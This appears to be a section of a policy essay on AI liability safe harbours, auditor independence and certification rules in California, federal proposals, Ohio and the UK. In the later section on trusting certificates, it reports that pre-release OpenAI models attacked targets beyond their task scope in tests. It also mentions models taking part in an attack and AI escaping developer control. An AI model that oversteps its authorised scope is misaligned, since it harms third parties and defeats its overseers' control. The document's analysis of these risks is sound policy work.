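California's SB 813 shows how a safe harbour can disappear as a bill moves through a legislature. The bill's first version would have made occupational therapists keep patient records for ten years instead of seven and had nothing to do with AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions.

Legislators then replaced the whole text. Under the new version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. An affirmative defence would let a defendant sued over an injury or property damage avoid liability by proving that the model or application was certified at the time of the injury. The next version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. By January 2026 the bill had dropped the presumption and instead provided for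 a state commission and "independent verification organizations". Later amendments removed the commission too.

The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after its liability protections had been removed. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, which is the weakest effect compliance can have. The law does not require anyone to hire a verifier, and nobody becomes liable merely for failing to meet one of its standards.

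A relevant audit can help either side. A companion law signed the same day, AB 1405, requires auditors to describe each fault they find and, where appropriate, how to fix it. If the developer in the invented case had received such a report and done nothing, the port would want to show it to the jury. So a developer with something to hide may prefer not to commission an audit, which SB 813 allows.

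AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the signed law does not. An auditor that breaks the rules gets a chance to fix the problem before it can lose its registration.

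The audits covered by the two laws assess a firm's "internal controls, processes, or systems", so neither law guarantees a test of how an AI behaves. California moved away from an earlier draft of SB 813 that defined an audit as a check on whether the AI itself met minimum safety and reliability requirements.

### Who would decide under the federal proposals

Anthropic has circulated a draft AEGIS Act in Congress that would require the largest developers to undergo outside evaluation. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the model threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological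 weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control.

The draft would also override some state rules on outside evaluation. It was still an early, private document on 5 November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In the framework behind the draft, Anthropic (2026) argued that compliance should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said again on 30 November that firms should remain liable in tort even if they met the new requirements, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

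OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 also lacks a blanket safe harbour. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint's evaluator could not block a release, which leaves liability as the backstop. She adds that the industry of private assessors the blueprint relies on would have to be built from scratch. This is a practical objection to any system of certificates, because a legislature can require audits long before enough people know how to do them.

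Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offers developers immunity when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI tool to serve a client and the tool makes an error. It does not protect reckless developers. To qualify, a developer must publish documents describing the model and its intended behaviour, tell professionals about its known failures and suitable uses, and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious failure.

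The RISE Act has no independent certifier, so a court would decide afterwards whether the documents were good enough. Disclosure is a reasonable condition when the user is a doctor, who can read a warning and check the AI's answer. The port could not have protected itself by reading the freight company's documentation, and the immunity would not apply to the port's claim anyway. Like other pending federal bills, the Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for binding rules on advanced models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under a divided government.

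### Two defences already in use

Ohio has offered a safe harbour for data security since 2018. When hackers steal personal data, a business can defeat a tort claim over poor security by proving that it had a written security programme and followed it. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and suit the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme to match.

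No official certifies the programme in advance. The business, which holds most of the evidence, has to prove its case in court, and the standard can change without a new statute. But the business cannot know beforehand whether a judge will accept its programme. Several states, including Utah and Connecticut, have adopted versions, though Connecticut's only blocks punitive damages. Few if any published rulings have depended on Ohio's defence, partly because many data breach cases settle early, so nobody can say whether it has improved security.

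Under the British model, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty of a crime if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or that it was reasonable to have none. The government has published guidance on matters such as risk assessment, training and monitoring, but warns that following it strictly will not always be enough, because a firm must also deal with any unusual risks it faces.

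The fraud offence is too new to have much of a record, but a similar defence for bribery dates from 2011. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishing firm with about 30 staff, used this defence after its own management reported bribes to the police. The firm argued that a small business needed only simple controls. In 2018 a jury disagreed and convicted the firm. By then Skansen had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty.

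One benefit of applying the British approach to owners of AI-run companies is that it would remove the advantage negligence law gives to owners who stay uninvolved. If a statute made owners liable for failing to prevent a disaster, an owner who did nothing would normally have no defence. The statute would have to name AI systems, because an AI is not a legal person.

It would also need a different test of size. The British offence applies to organisations that exceed two of three thresholds: 250 employees, £36 million in turnover and £18 million in assets. A freight company run by an AI might have no employees, and its $20 million is only about £15 million. A threshold based on what the AI can do would be harder to avoid.

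### Whether anyone can trust a certificate

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task in simulations. It did so without being asked, and more often than an earlier OpenAI model. The tests ran without the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking, so they do not show how often the public version would do this. Still, a newer model can behave worse than an earlier one, so a certificate for one model should not automatically pass to its successor. SB 3444, the Illinois bill, would have let developers skip new reports when they did not expect a material change.

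The same month, news outlets reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. This is some evidence that developers' tests can find serious problems and that developers will sometimes act on them. But OpenAI chose both the tests and the pass mark. If passing had also given it immunity from a $2 billion claim, it would have had another reason to set an easier test.

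Outside testers also face a growing technical problem. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that as models become more powerful, it gets harder to understand why they act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Her institute still supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers.

Evaluators may also depend on the firms they examine. The research group METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. It also used a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. An evaluator that cannot afford such an investigation without the developer's help may struggle to begin one the developer opposes. Neither fact shows that METR was lenient with OpenAI.

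California's laws and the AEGIS draft let developers pay their auditors. SB 813 and the draft forbid fees that depend on the result, but the auditor still knows that the client can hire someone else next year. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

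The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors by lottery, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A legislature could copy this by charging developers a levy and letting a public agency choose the evaluators. Rechecking AI evaluations would be harder than rechecking chimney readings, which are fairly objective, because two competent testers can disagree about what a model would do.

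Standards also go out of date. Ohio's one-year grace period may be fine for password rules, but a developer can release several new models in a year. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require independent evaluation for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Frequent tests cost more, and they do little good if they are outdated. The regulator should therefore be able to add an urgent test as soon as someone discovers a new danger.

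A certificate can become worthless when the system changes, even if the model stays the same. For example, the owner might give the model new instructions, connect it to a payment system or remove a filter. A certificate should therefore identify the model version, its instructions, its tools and its permissions, and any change that could increase the danger should suspend protection until someone retests the system. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because otherwise an owner might leave a known vulnerability open for weeks to avoid losing protection.

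### A checklist for judging a draft

| Question | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies? | An evaluator whom a public agency assigns and pays from a levy | The firm picks its own auditor, or certifies itself |
| What does the certificate cover? | A named version, with its instructions, tools and permissions | A company's whole range of products, or only its paperwork |
| How long does it last? | A few months for developers, with continuous monitoring by owners | No expiry date, or one that only the firm can bring forward |
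| Who bears the burden of proof? | The firm proves that it met each condition and hands over its logs and test results | The victim must disprove compliance without access to the records |
| What ends the protection? | A dangerous change, an ignored warning, lapsed insurance or misleading the evaluator | Only deliberate or reckless harm |
| Who pays if the certificate was wrong? | The victim can sue a careless certifier, which must carry insurance | The certifier is immune and the firm keeps its protection |
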